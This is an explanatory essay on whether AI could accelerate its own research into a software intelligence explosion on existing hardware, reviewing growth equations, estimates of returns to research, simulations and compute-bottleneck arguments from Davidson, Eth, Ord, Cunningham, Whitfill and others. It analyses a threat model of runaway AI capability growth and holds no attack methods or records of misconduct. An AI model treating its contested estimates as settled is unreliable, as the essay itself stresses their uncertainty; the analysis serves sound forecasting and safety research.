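Some limits on existing hardware are firm. A company that uses 40% of its chips' capacity can gain at most 2.5-fold by using them better. Byrnes adds that a program can't store a number in less than one bit, so a training run that uses 8-bit numbers could shrink them at most 8-fold. Even if the chips sped up in proportion, which they aren't built to do, the two gains would multiply to at most 20-fold. A forecaster who knew how a company trains its models could tighten this bound a lot.

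Scaling laws give a lower bound on the loss of a given training recipe, but a different recipe could reach a lower loss. A model can also become much more capable while its loss hardly changes, as o3 did.

The human brain learns to do research with roughly 10^23 to 10^25 operations. If chips can run an equally good algorithm despite their slower memory, training a human-level researcher should take no more than about a tenth of the compute in a 10^26-operation training run, and perhaps a thousandth.

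Nobody has established an upper bound on how much AI could improve without new chips. Computer scientists can prove how many steps some sorting problems require, but they have no comparable proof for learning to do research. A further gain of 10-fold or a billion-fold from better learning methods would be consistent with everything known about deep learning, and researchers can't say which new abilities either gain would bring.

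## When would self-improvement speed itself up?

Gains on existing hardware could come at a steady pace, or each gain could make the next one come sooner. Better AI speeds up the search for improvements, but the easiest improvements run out. Several researchers have put these two effects into equations and used measurements from deep learning to estimate which is stronger.

### Why scaling laws seem to imply a fizzle

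In *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* (2022), Beren Millidge tried to update Yudkowsky's comparison of self-improvement to a nuclear pile. The pile's multiplication factor becomes k, the amount of further intelligence an AI can produce for each unit it gains. Millidge pointed out that every known scaling law is a power law with strongly diminishing returns, and inferred that k is below 1, so growth would die out. The Chinchilla formula illustrates the diminishing returns. With the refitted constants, the first 100-fold increase in compute beyond Chinchilla's lowers the loss by 0.088, and the next by only 0.039.

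This is a good argument about an AI that can improve only by using more compute, and Millidge limited the conclusion to progress "solely by scaling existing models". On existing hardware, though, the feedback comes from a more capable model finding better algorithms, which raise effective compute and so make the next model more capable. A scaling law describes only the last step, from effective compute to capability. The argument includes no estimate of how much a more capable model helps to find better algorithms, and Millidge said this was the part people knew least about.

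The whole loop can speed up even if one step has diminishing returns, because another step may have increasing returns. Whether returns look diminishing also depends on the scale used to measure them. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives the example of chess ratings. A program that gains 50 Elo points every year improves linearly on that scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, rising by a third each year. Similarly, each further drop in loss might need much more compute than the last but also help research much more.

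### Ideas that get harder to find

Most models fill the gap with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes it as a standard way to model how research produces ideas. For AI, it looks like this:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and δ sets how productive that labour is. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people working at the same time get in each other's way and duplicate work. β is above zero, because ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. (It has nothing to do with the β in the Chinchilla formula.)

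With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. Automated researchers run on chips, so if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them, and L grows along with A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress speeds up only if λ is greater than β. In this model, full automation isn't enough by itself to produce the explosion that Good expected.

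Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one version of the example, and only 1.5 times as many in the other.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, tripling | Months | Papers needed, rising by half | Months |
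|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.84 |

In the second version, the doubling times never add up to more than eight months, however many doublings there are, so efficiency would become infinite in eight months. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to prevent this. If the number of papers exactly doubled each time, every doubling of efficiency would take two months.

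They summarise this with a number, r, the number of times software doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. In Jones's equation, r is λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the table, r is about 0.6 in the first version and 1.7 in the second.

Software progress can be fast even if each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would then improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from all sources. If r is 3 instead, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

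### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does the research by comparing how fast a field's software improved with how fast its research effort grew. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, in a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also cite 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a kind of optimisation problem), 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. They guess a higher range, 1 to 4, for AI software as a whole because these figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after pretraining. They lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stays fixed, because past researchers had more compute for experiments every year.

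In the later paper that tried to count the remaining software improvements, Davidson and Houlden reached a central estimate of 1.2 through a series of adjustments:

| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and harnesses improve too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
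| Larger hardware no longer opens up new, easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Only the first row estimates r directly. The second row doubles that estimate, as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. If the multiplier were 1.7, the final estimate of r would be about 1.0, and nearly all of the acceleration would disappear. If it were 2.5, the final estimate would be about 1.5. Davidson and Houlden allow for errors in such judgements with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

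### Simulating an explosion

Davidson and Houlden then simulated what would happen after AI replaced each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. They assumed software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Most of their methods for estimating this speedup, including surveys of AI researchers, gave central figures between 10 and 28. They chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have found some easy improvements. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero when software reaches its limit, which they put 6 to 16 years of progress away.

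| Progress, in years at the recent pace | Chance of it within one year | Chance of it within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They attribute half of recent AI progress to compute and half to software, so six years' worth of software progress at the recent pace counts as three years of overall progress. The need to train each new model hardly changes the results, because AI can use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training runs. In another version, AI's contribution builds up gradually before full automation, and the chance of at least 10 years' progress in one year rises to 32%. That version also starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

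The feedback loop seems to contribute little to the main results. If software progress jumped when AI took over and then stayed at a constant pace, three years of total progress in one year would require a jump of at least 6-fold, which has a 60% chance under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions. Ten years of progress would require at least a 20-fold jump, which has a 17% chance. The simulation, which includes the feedback loop, gives almost the same probabilities, 57% and 18%. At an r of 1.2, each doubling of software makes progress only about 3.5% faster, and in some simulated runs progress slows down. The main probabilities therefore depend at least as much on the guess about the initial jump as on the estimate of r.

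### The strength of the loop today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough, without assuming that AI has replaced human researchers. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × research effort's response to capability × capability's response to efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity or a combination of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed.

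The return to research is a more general form of r. If growth has been steady, the return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Effort combines people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year. Growth compounds, so they use logarithms to compare the rates, which gives a return of ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

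Capability's response to efficiency comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. A 2.7-fold increase in effective compute goes with about 6.5 more points, or roughly 4.5 points per doubling. The condition then becomes

1 × research effort's response × 6.5 > 1

Research effort therefore has to rise by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each extra ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

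Nobody has measured this response well. Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey about another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them 4 times as productive. If the 16 points produced the whole increase, each point raised productivity by (ln 4)/16, or about 9%.

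The product of the three terms is then 0.56. A 10% gain in efficiency would eventually lead to a further 5.6%, then 3.2% and so on, for a total of about 23%. AI would more than double the effect of each discovery, but progress would still slow if people and compute stopped growing.

### One different estimate reverses the answer

Cunningham and colleagues also list Ho's newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year, but don't calculate what it would imply. With 10-fold growth, the return to research is ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1. The threshold falls to about 7% per ECI point, so a response of 9% is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates, including both ends of Ho's range, but only the 3-fold row comes from Cunningham and colleagues.

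| Growth in efficiency per year | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 24% | 0.36 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9.4% | 0.92 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7.3% | 1.18 |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 4.3% | 2.0 |

Self-improvement would speed itself up if efficiency has been growing more than about 7-fold a year, a threshold well inside the range of published estimates. This threshold assumes that research effort has grown 3-fold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew 5-fold a year instead, 10-fold growth in efficiency would give a loop strength of only 0.8, which is too low for self-improvement to speed itself up.

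The 9% figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the reported 4-fold gain very likely an overestimate, since engineers were judging their own productivity. The gain also applies only to people's work, which is one part of research. By an estimate they cite, researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, making people 4 times as productive multiplies the total by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Each ECI point then adds only 2.9%, and the loop stays below 1 even if efficiency grows 50-fold a year.

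Another way to estimate the response gives similarly low numbers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from 2023 data that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. If a company spent a fifth of its research budget on running AI, each point would add 3% to 6% to its research effort. To reach 15%, it would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI. AI companies publish almost nothing about this share, although OpenAI's report suggests it is rising quickly.

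But the 9% is an average over 16 points, and the response may have been larger over the most recent ones. If engineers became twice as productive over the first 12 points and twice as productive again over the last four, the recent response would be 17% per point, before any correction for labour's share. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the response to increase, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. These estimates make it likely that the loop was still too weak in mid-2026, but they don't show how long it will stay that way.

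Looking at a single company may also miss part of the loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently derives nearly the same threshold and applies it to several companies that learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have a loop strength of 0.6, and each passes half of its gains to the other. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they have a loop strength of 1.1. Burtsev adds that fast progress doesn't prove a loop is above 1, because a company can also progress quickly by hiring people and buying chips. A loop that has just passed 1 may be too weak to notice.

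### Acceleration in narrow abilities

An AI can improve algorithms without being good at everything. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration includes only the narrow capabilities useful for this work, not the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. AI could get better at optimising training programs at an accelerating rate while its ability to run a business or treat patients improved slowly.

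Broad capabilities accelerate only if they keep responding to better algorithms. In an invented example, algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold in the first year, 9-fold in the second and 27-fold in the third. At 6.5 points per 2.7-fold increase, narrow capability rises by about 7, 14 and 21 points. Broad capability gains the same amount in the first year, but each year after that, the same increase in efficiency adds only a third as much to it as the year before, perhaps because the AI lacks data about the work. Broad capability then rises by about 7, 5 and 2 points, so its growth slows while efficiency and narrow capability accelerate.

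Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mainly in areas where AI can easily check its own work, such as software, games and mathematics. It could still spread. An AI that was only trying to raise benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with everything else. Narrow acceleration also weakens the calibration, because if AI's research skills rise faster than its overall ECI score, the effect of each ECI point on research could change quickly.

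The choice of measure can even make progress look infinite when it isn't. Ord considers the average time an AI works before making a mistake. An AI that makes a mistake in 1% of hours lasts about 100 hours, and one that makes a mistake in 0.1% of hours lasts about 1,000. An AI that never made mistakes would have an infinite score, but it would only be perfectly reliable at one kind of task. Ord says METR's time horizon is somewhat similar, and could become infinite for the tasks in the test while the AI still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

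### The time each generation takes

If r stays above 1, efficiency in Jones's equation becomes infinite by some finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality, an AI has to find an improvement, and developers have to build it into the next system, before it can help find another. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time". If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into a year. Each generation adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by any date.

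Capability can grow extremely fast without becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose each generation takes six months and squares the AI's capability, which starts at 10. After two years it would be 10^16. For capability to become infinite in a finite time, generations have to get shorter quickly enough. If the first takes a year, the next six months, the next three months and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. Capability would then grow without limit within those two years, even if each generation added only a small, fixed amount.

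Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero. An AI can rewrite its harness in seconds, but the gains from doing so will probably run out if the model itself doesn't change. Improvements to pretraining take months to yield gains, and new ways of making chips take decades. Eth and Davidson argue that efficiency gains can shorten training. For example, a company could use a 30-fold gain to train a model with 10 times as much effective compute in a third of the time. This would reduce the generation time, but probably not without limit.

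Ord finds it plausible that growth would go through several phases. As AI took over more of the work, generations would get shorter and progress would grow faster than exponentially. Once generations could not get shorter, growth would become exponential at a much higher rate, and it would eventually level off. If each generation improved an AI by 50%, shortening generations from six months to one month would raise annual growth from 2.25-fold to about 130-fold. How short a generation can become therefore matters much more than the dispute over infinite growth.

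The length of a development cycle also limits how quickly progress can accelerate. In Burtsev's model, an extra gain is multiplied each cycle by at most the strength of the loop. If the strength is 1.18, as the 10-fold estimate implies, and a cycle takes six months, the gain would grow by at most 18% per cycle, or 39% a year. So even the estimate that reverses Cunningham and colleagues' answer doesn't imply an explosion within weeks, unless the loop becomes stronger or the cycle much shorter.

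### Borrowed equations and sparse data

The main objection to these models is that their equations come from a very different setting. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that Jones was describing whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion, research effort would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Jones's equation also sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately. In practice, they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

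Most of the models also treat better AI as equivalent to more copies of the same AI. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world, while a few researchers much smarter than any person might have a large effect. Nobody has good data on how many ordinary researchers it would take to match a smarter one.

Even the data on human research are poor. Some estimates of r measure research effort by the number of published papers, but language models also benefited from ideas in other fields. For example, the transformer's inventors took residual connections, a way of passing information around a layer, from image recognition. Ho and Whitfill therefore also estimated r using OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. The logarithm of efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, that of compute by 1.3 and that of staff by 0.85. If compute gets two-thirds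 of the weight and staff one-third, research effort grew by 1.15, so r is about 0.96. The true figure could be higher, because this method leaves out the academic research that OpenAI also used, which probably grew more slowly.

The figure could be much lower if compute stopped growing, depending on how well AI labour can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that AI labour can replace compute in one model of research but not in another.

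Eth and Davidson defend Jones's equation by arguing that many technologies have followed a similar pattern. For transistors and solar panels, each doubling of total production cut costs by a roughly constant percentage over decades. The pattern also makes sense if researchers find the easy ideas first and each idea improves software by some percentage. They admit this evidence is mostly speculative or indirect, but they think the equation is substantially more plausible than the main alternatives.

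Cunningham and colleagues agree that nobody knows the right equation for how people, AI and compute combine, but their condition needs only the current strength of each link, which companies could measure. It can show whether self-improvement is speeding itself up now, but not how long the acceleration would last, because the links can weaken as AI improves, as they do in a temporary growth spurt. Ord adds that without strong assumptions about the equation, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion. A loop strength of 1.1 today might fall to 0.8 after two more generations, or rise to 1.5.

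Readers of Davidson and Houlden's paper made a different criticism, that the simulation makes guesses look more rigorous than they are. One asked why better teaching material should improve learning by at most 300-fold when nothing in the paper ruled out 3,000-fold or 3-million-fold. Davidson replied that the uncertainty is real, and that precise equations let other people see the assumptions and try their own. He also conceded that he had probably understated the uncertainty about the limits of software. His reply is a good defence of building the model, but the 57% and 18% figures are still not much more reliable than the guesses behind them.

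## Would too little computing power for experiments stop it?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, but most growth models of self-improvement treat research as a product of labour alone. If AI multiplied research labour a thousandfold on existing hardware, each researcher would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this shortage the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, although he doesn't think the objection succeeds.

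### What laboratories spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Epoch worked from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but they spread the research cost over "multiple years", so Epoch assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion.

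Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail and people stop to debug them.

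Heavy spending on experiments doesn't prove that progress depends on them, because a company would spend the same way if chips were a cheap alternative to hiring.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one frontier developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. If a million researchers shared the $4.5 billion that OpenAI didn't spend on final training runs in 2024, each would get $4,500 a year, enough to rent one H100 chip for about three months at $2 an hour. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026. Even if all of that went to the million researchers, each could rent only about three chips for the year.

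The AI researchers also need chips to run on. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, a leading company uses 35% of its compute for experiments and only 5% to 10% for running its AIs. That split makes sense if experiments are the scarcer input.

### A ceiling, or none

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

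Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute (unrelated to the α in the Chinchilla formula). The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company will use about σ% more compute per worker.

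Suppose both inputs have equal weight and start at 1, and labour then grows to 1,000 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the pace becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 1.998. Even unlimited labour could only double the pace. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and the pace becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or about 266, and it keeps rising without limit as labour grows.

| Research labour | Pace if σ = 0.5 | Pace if σ = 0.83 | Pace if σ = 1 | Pace if σ = 2 |
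|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on the pace of progress. Near that ceiling, extra AI researchers add almost nothing, while new ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows again.

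Researchers at Epoch made this argument with a σ of 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about 5. According to Forethought, economists' estimates imply ceilings between 2 and 100. Davidson objects that these studies cover settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. He is right that factories are a poor guide, but this leaves σ unknown, which supports neither side.

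Even without a ceiling, a shortage of compute could prevent self-sustaining acceleration. If σ is 1, the effect of extra labour depends on labour's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about two-thirds, so with fixed compute they would divide every estimate of r, the return to research, by three. Their central estimates, from 1.2 to 1.9, would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, below the threshold of 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues use the undivided figures to calculate that full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it.

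Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller deduction for fixed experiment compute, from 4 to 3. If they had divided by three instead, their final estimate of r would have been about 0.5 rather than 1.2.

### One set of purchases, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu made a first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. (The dates they list add up to only 25.)

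For each observation, Whitfill and Wu estimated the company's headcount, wages, research compute and the price of renting its chips. Compute became much cheaper relative to labour over the period. They measured how much more compute per employee the companies used as this happened, allowing for permanent differences between companies. The slope of that relationship on logarithmic scales is σ. They estimated it at 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute and there is no ceiling.

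They then repeated the estimate, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. This time σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. The price of computing halves while wages stay the same, and a company responds by buying four times as much compute per researcher, so σ is 2 when measured in raw compute. Meanwhile, the largest training runs become eight times as big. An experiment of that size now costs four times as much as before, and the company can run only half as many per researcher, so σ is 0.5 when measured in experiments.

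The right calculation depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. Raw compute is the right measure if researchers can test a new optimiser with the same small run whatever the size of their best model. If the test has to use a fixed share of the compute in the largest run, say 1%, the right measure is the number of large experiments they can run.

Whitfill and Wu point out that if the raw-compute version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed the answer completely. However, the data for the second version are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments each company could run, which is what the second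 version is meant to measure. They admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

Epoch's breakdown suggests that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on final runs, not a third as much. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio had stayed constant over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with large experiments |
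|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for outside influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies a ceiling, though a high one of more than 300 times the current pace. The second column is more consistent, which is expected because every row makes the same assumption about research compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

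Newer work hasn't settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds a software intelligence explosion in 49% of simulated cases, but its model excludes, by design, any limit from experiment compute. The 49% is therefore the chance of an explosion if a shortage of compute for experiments doesn't limit progress.

### Do tests have to grow with the largest models?

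Davidson argues that AI researchers could learn from smaller tests. If a lab can learn as much from a test a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand of them with the computing power that one full-size test would use.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence that small tests often work. Barnett listed 36 pretraining methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then added up the operations in the experiments that first introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half with only eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no operations because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, while a training run of 10^26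 operations is about 2.5 million times larger.

The number of operations used in the experiments behind such methods has grown about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% range from 1.9 to 3.4. The training compute of notable models has grown faster, at 4.1-fold a year, so experiments have been shrinking relative to the largest runs. This is evidence against the strict version of the objection, that experiments must grow as fast as the largest runs. But Barnett could count only published experiments, so his totals omit failed ideas, most later checks at full scale and everything the leading closed labs kept secret. Researchers also can't publish experiments they lack the resources to run, so the trend may partly reflect their budgets.

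Shrinking tests once also wouldn't remove a ceiling on their number. If each test always needs a thousandth of the computing power of the largest run, the company can run more tests, but the number stops growing when its supply of chips does. For the number to keep growing, AI would have to find ways to learn from ever smaller tests. Chan and colleagues think this is plausible but say only more data can settle it. One reason for doubt is that some architectures changed rank between model sizes in Tay's and Zhao's experiments.

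Davidson adds that if the objection were right, progress should already have slowed. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of large experiments the world can run has fallen for a decade, yet progress hasn't slowed. Cunningham and colleagues cite chip growth of about 3.3-fold a year. If that rate and the 4.1-fold annual growth in training compute had both held for ten years, the number of possible large experiments would have fallen about 9-fold.

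This is a strong argument against a σ near zero, because at that value companies couldn't have made up for lost experiments by hiring more researchers. It is weaker against a σ of 0.7 or 0.8, since the number of researchers grew very quickly. Some of the measured progress also came from scale-dependent improvements, which become more valuable as training runs grow and so can hide a slowdown in new ideas.

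### Better choices and more efficient code

Automated researchers might also choose their experiments better. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee rather than its median one. Eight people's guesses are weak evidence, but some experiments are clearly wasted. Karpathy's agent kept only about 20 of the 700 or so changes it tried, so an agent with perfect foresight would have needed a thirty-fifth as many experiments. Current agents are still far from that, and this saving has a limit too, unless better judgement also leads to better ideas.

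Davidson goes further and argues that gains in algorithmic efficiency remove the ceiling. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles the pace of progress whatever σ is. Acceleration then depends again on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

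This reply works only if experiments on models of a given ability stay useful. If every test needs a model close to the current best, the gain cancels out, because more efficient algorithms also raise the effective compute of the largest run. Chan and colleagues note the same problem. A company could avoid it for a while by reducing the compute its best model needs, instead of making the model more capable, and using the freed compute for experiments. It would then have many more AI researchers of the same quality, and could return to building smarter ones later. Nothing known about deep learning rules this out, but nobody has tried it on a large scale.

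Faster code that runs the same algorithms offers less, since chips can't exceed their peak capacity. Denain and Wu assume that the Chinese companies' pretraining runs used 15% to 35% of that capacity, so faster code could speed them up less than 7-fold. Experiments might gain somewhat more.

Davidson also mentions routes that need few large experiments, such as better harnesses, and argues that only one route has to work. He thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, mainly because he finds the lower ceilings implausible. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He thinks limited compute would make little difference until AI labour had grown by much more than a thousandfold. That seems too optimistic even within his own range, because a thousand times the labour would make progress only 10 times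 as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if it is 1.

### The time a training run takes

A company can't benefit from more chips or better ideas until it finishes the relevant training run. Frontier runs can last three months or more, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's run took 90 to 165 days. If each model had to finish training before it could help design the next, three-month runs would allow at most four generations a year, no matter how many AI researchers the company had.

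Companies can finish training sooner by using more chips at once. OpenAI's final training runs used about a tenth of its research computing budget for 2024, so all of its research chips working together could in principle have finished them in about five weeks. Experiments would have stopped in the meantime, and connecting so many chips is difficult. Efficiency gains can also shorten training, but using them this way leaves less of the gain for improving the model.

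A company can also keep improving one model after pretraining, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o for 18 months. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress.

Experiments also take time. If a useful test takes a week and its result determines what to test next, only 52 tests fit into a year, however many researchers plan them. Running tests in parallel helps only with questions that don't depend on each other's answers.

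### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and historical statistics. AI companies increased their staff, chips and data at the same time, so researchers can't tell from the records what would happen if only one of these inputs grew. In an experiment, they could change one input and hold the others fixed.

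| Experiment | Result if compute is a severe limit | Result if it is a mild one |
|---|---|---|
| Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets | Those with less compute find far fewer improvements, even with more AI help | AI help makes up for most of the missing compute |
| Retest discoveries from small runs in larger ones | Many gains shrink or change rank | Small tests correctly predict the gains |
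| Have many researchers work on the same problem separately, with equal compute | The best find little more than the others | The best find many times more |

Ho and Whitfill propose versions of the first two. The third would test whether better judgement can replace computing power, as Davidson expects. Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. They say an explosion might be less likely if most progress came from data, although AI can improve data too. Patel and Han later ran experiments of this kind on a small scale.

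Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ. A trial would have to vary labour as well as compute, for instance by giving some teams ten times as much AI help. With compute fixed and equal weights, ten times the labour should make research 1.8 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and 4.3 times as fast if it is 2, a difference that a well-run trial could probably detect. Distinguishing 0.83 from 1 would be much harder, because the predicted speedups are 2.8 and 3.2 times. Yet with a million times the labour, research would be 24 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 1,000 times as fast if it is 1. An affordable trial could therefore rule out a severe bottleneck without showing whether progress would reach a ceiling later.

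Researchers could gather some useful evidence without new experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether breakthroughs come mostly from labs with the most compute or from the same few people wherever they work. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much compute they use for experiments in each area of research, and how much for running AI researchers, on which they found no public data. METR (2026) doesn't find the evidence for any proposed bottleneck, including this one, overwhelming, so it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

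Testing whether small discoveries work at the frontier is hardest, because it takes a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford. Those companies presumably run such tests already when they choose the recipe for their next model, so publishing the results would cost far less than repeating the runs.

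## Is AI already speeding up AI research, and did forecasts see it coming?

AI companies released enough data in 2026 for outsiders to check some of these arguments against real development work. Several forecasters had already published their expectations, and comparing those with the data also tests how well people can predict self-improvement.

### What forecasters expected

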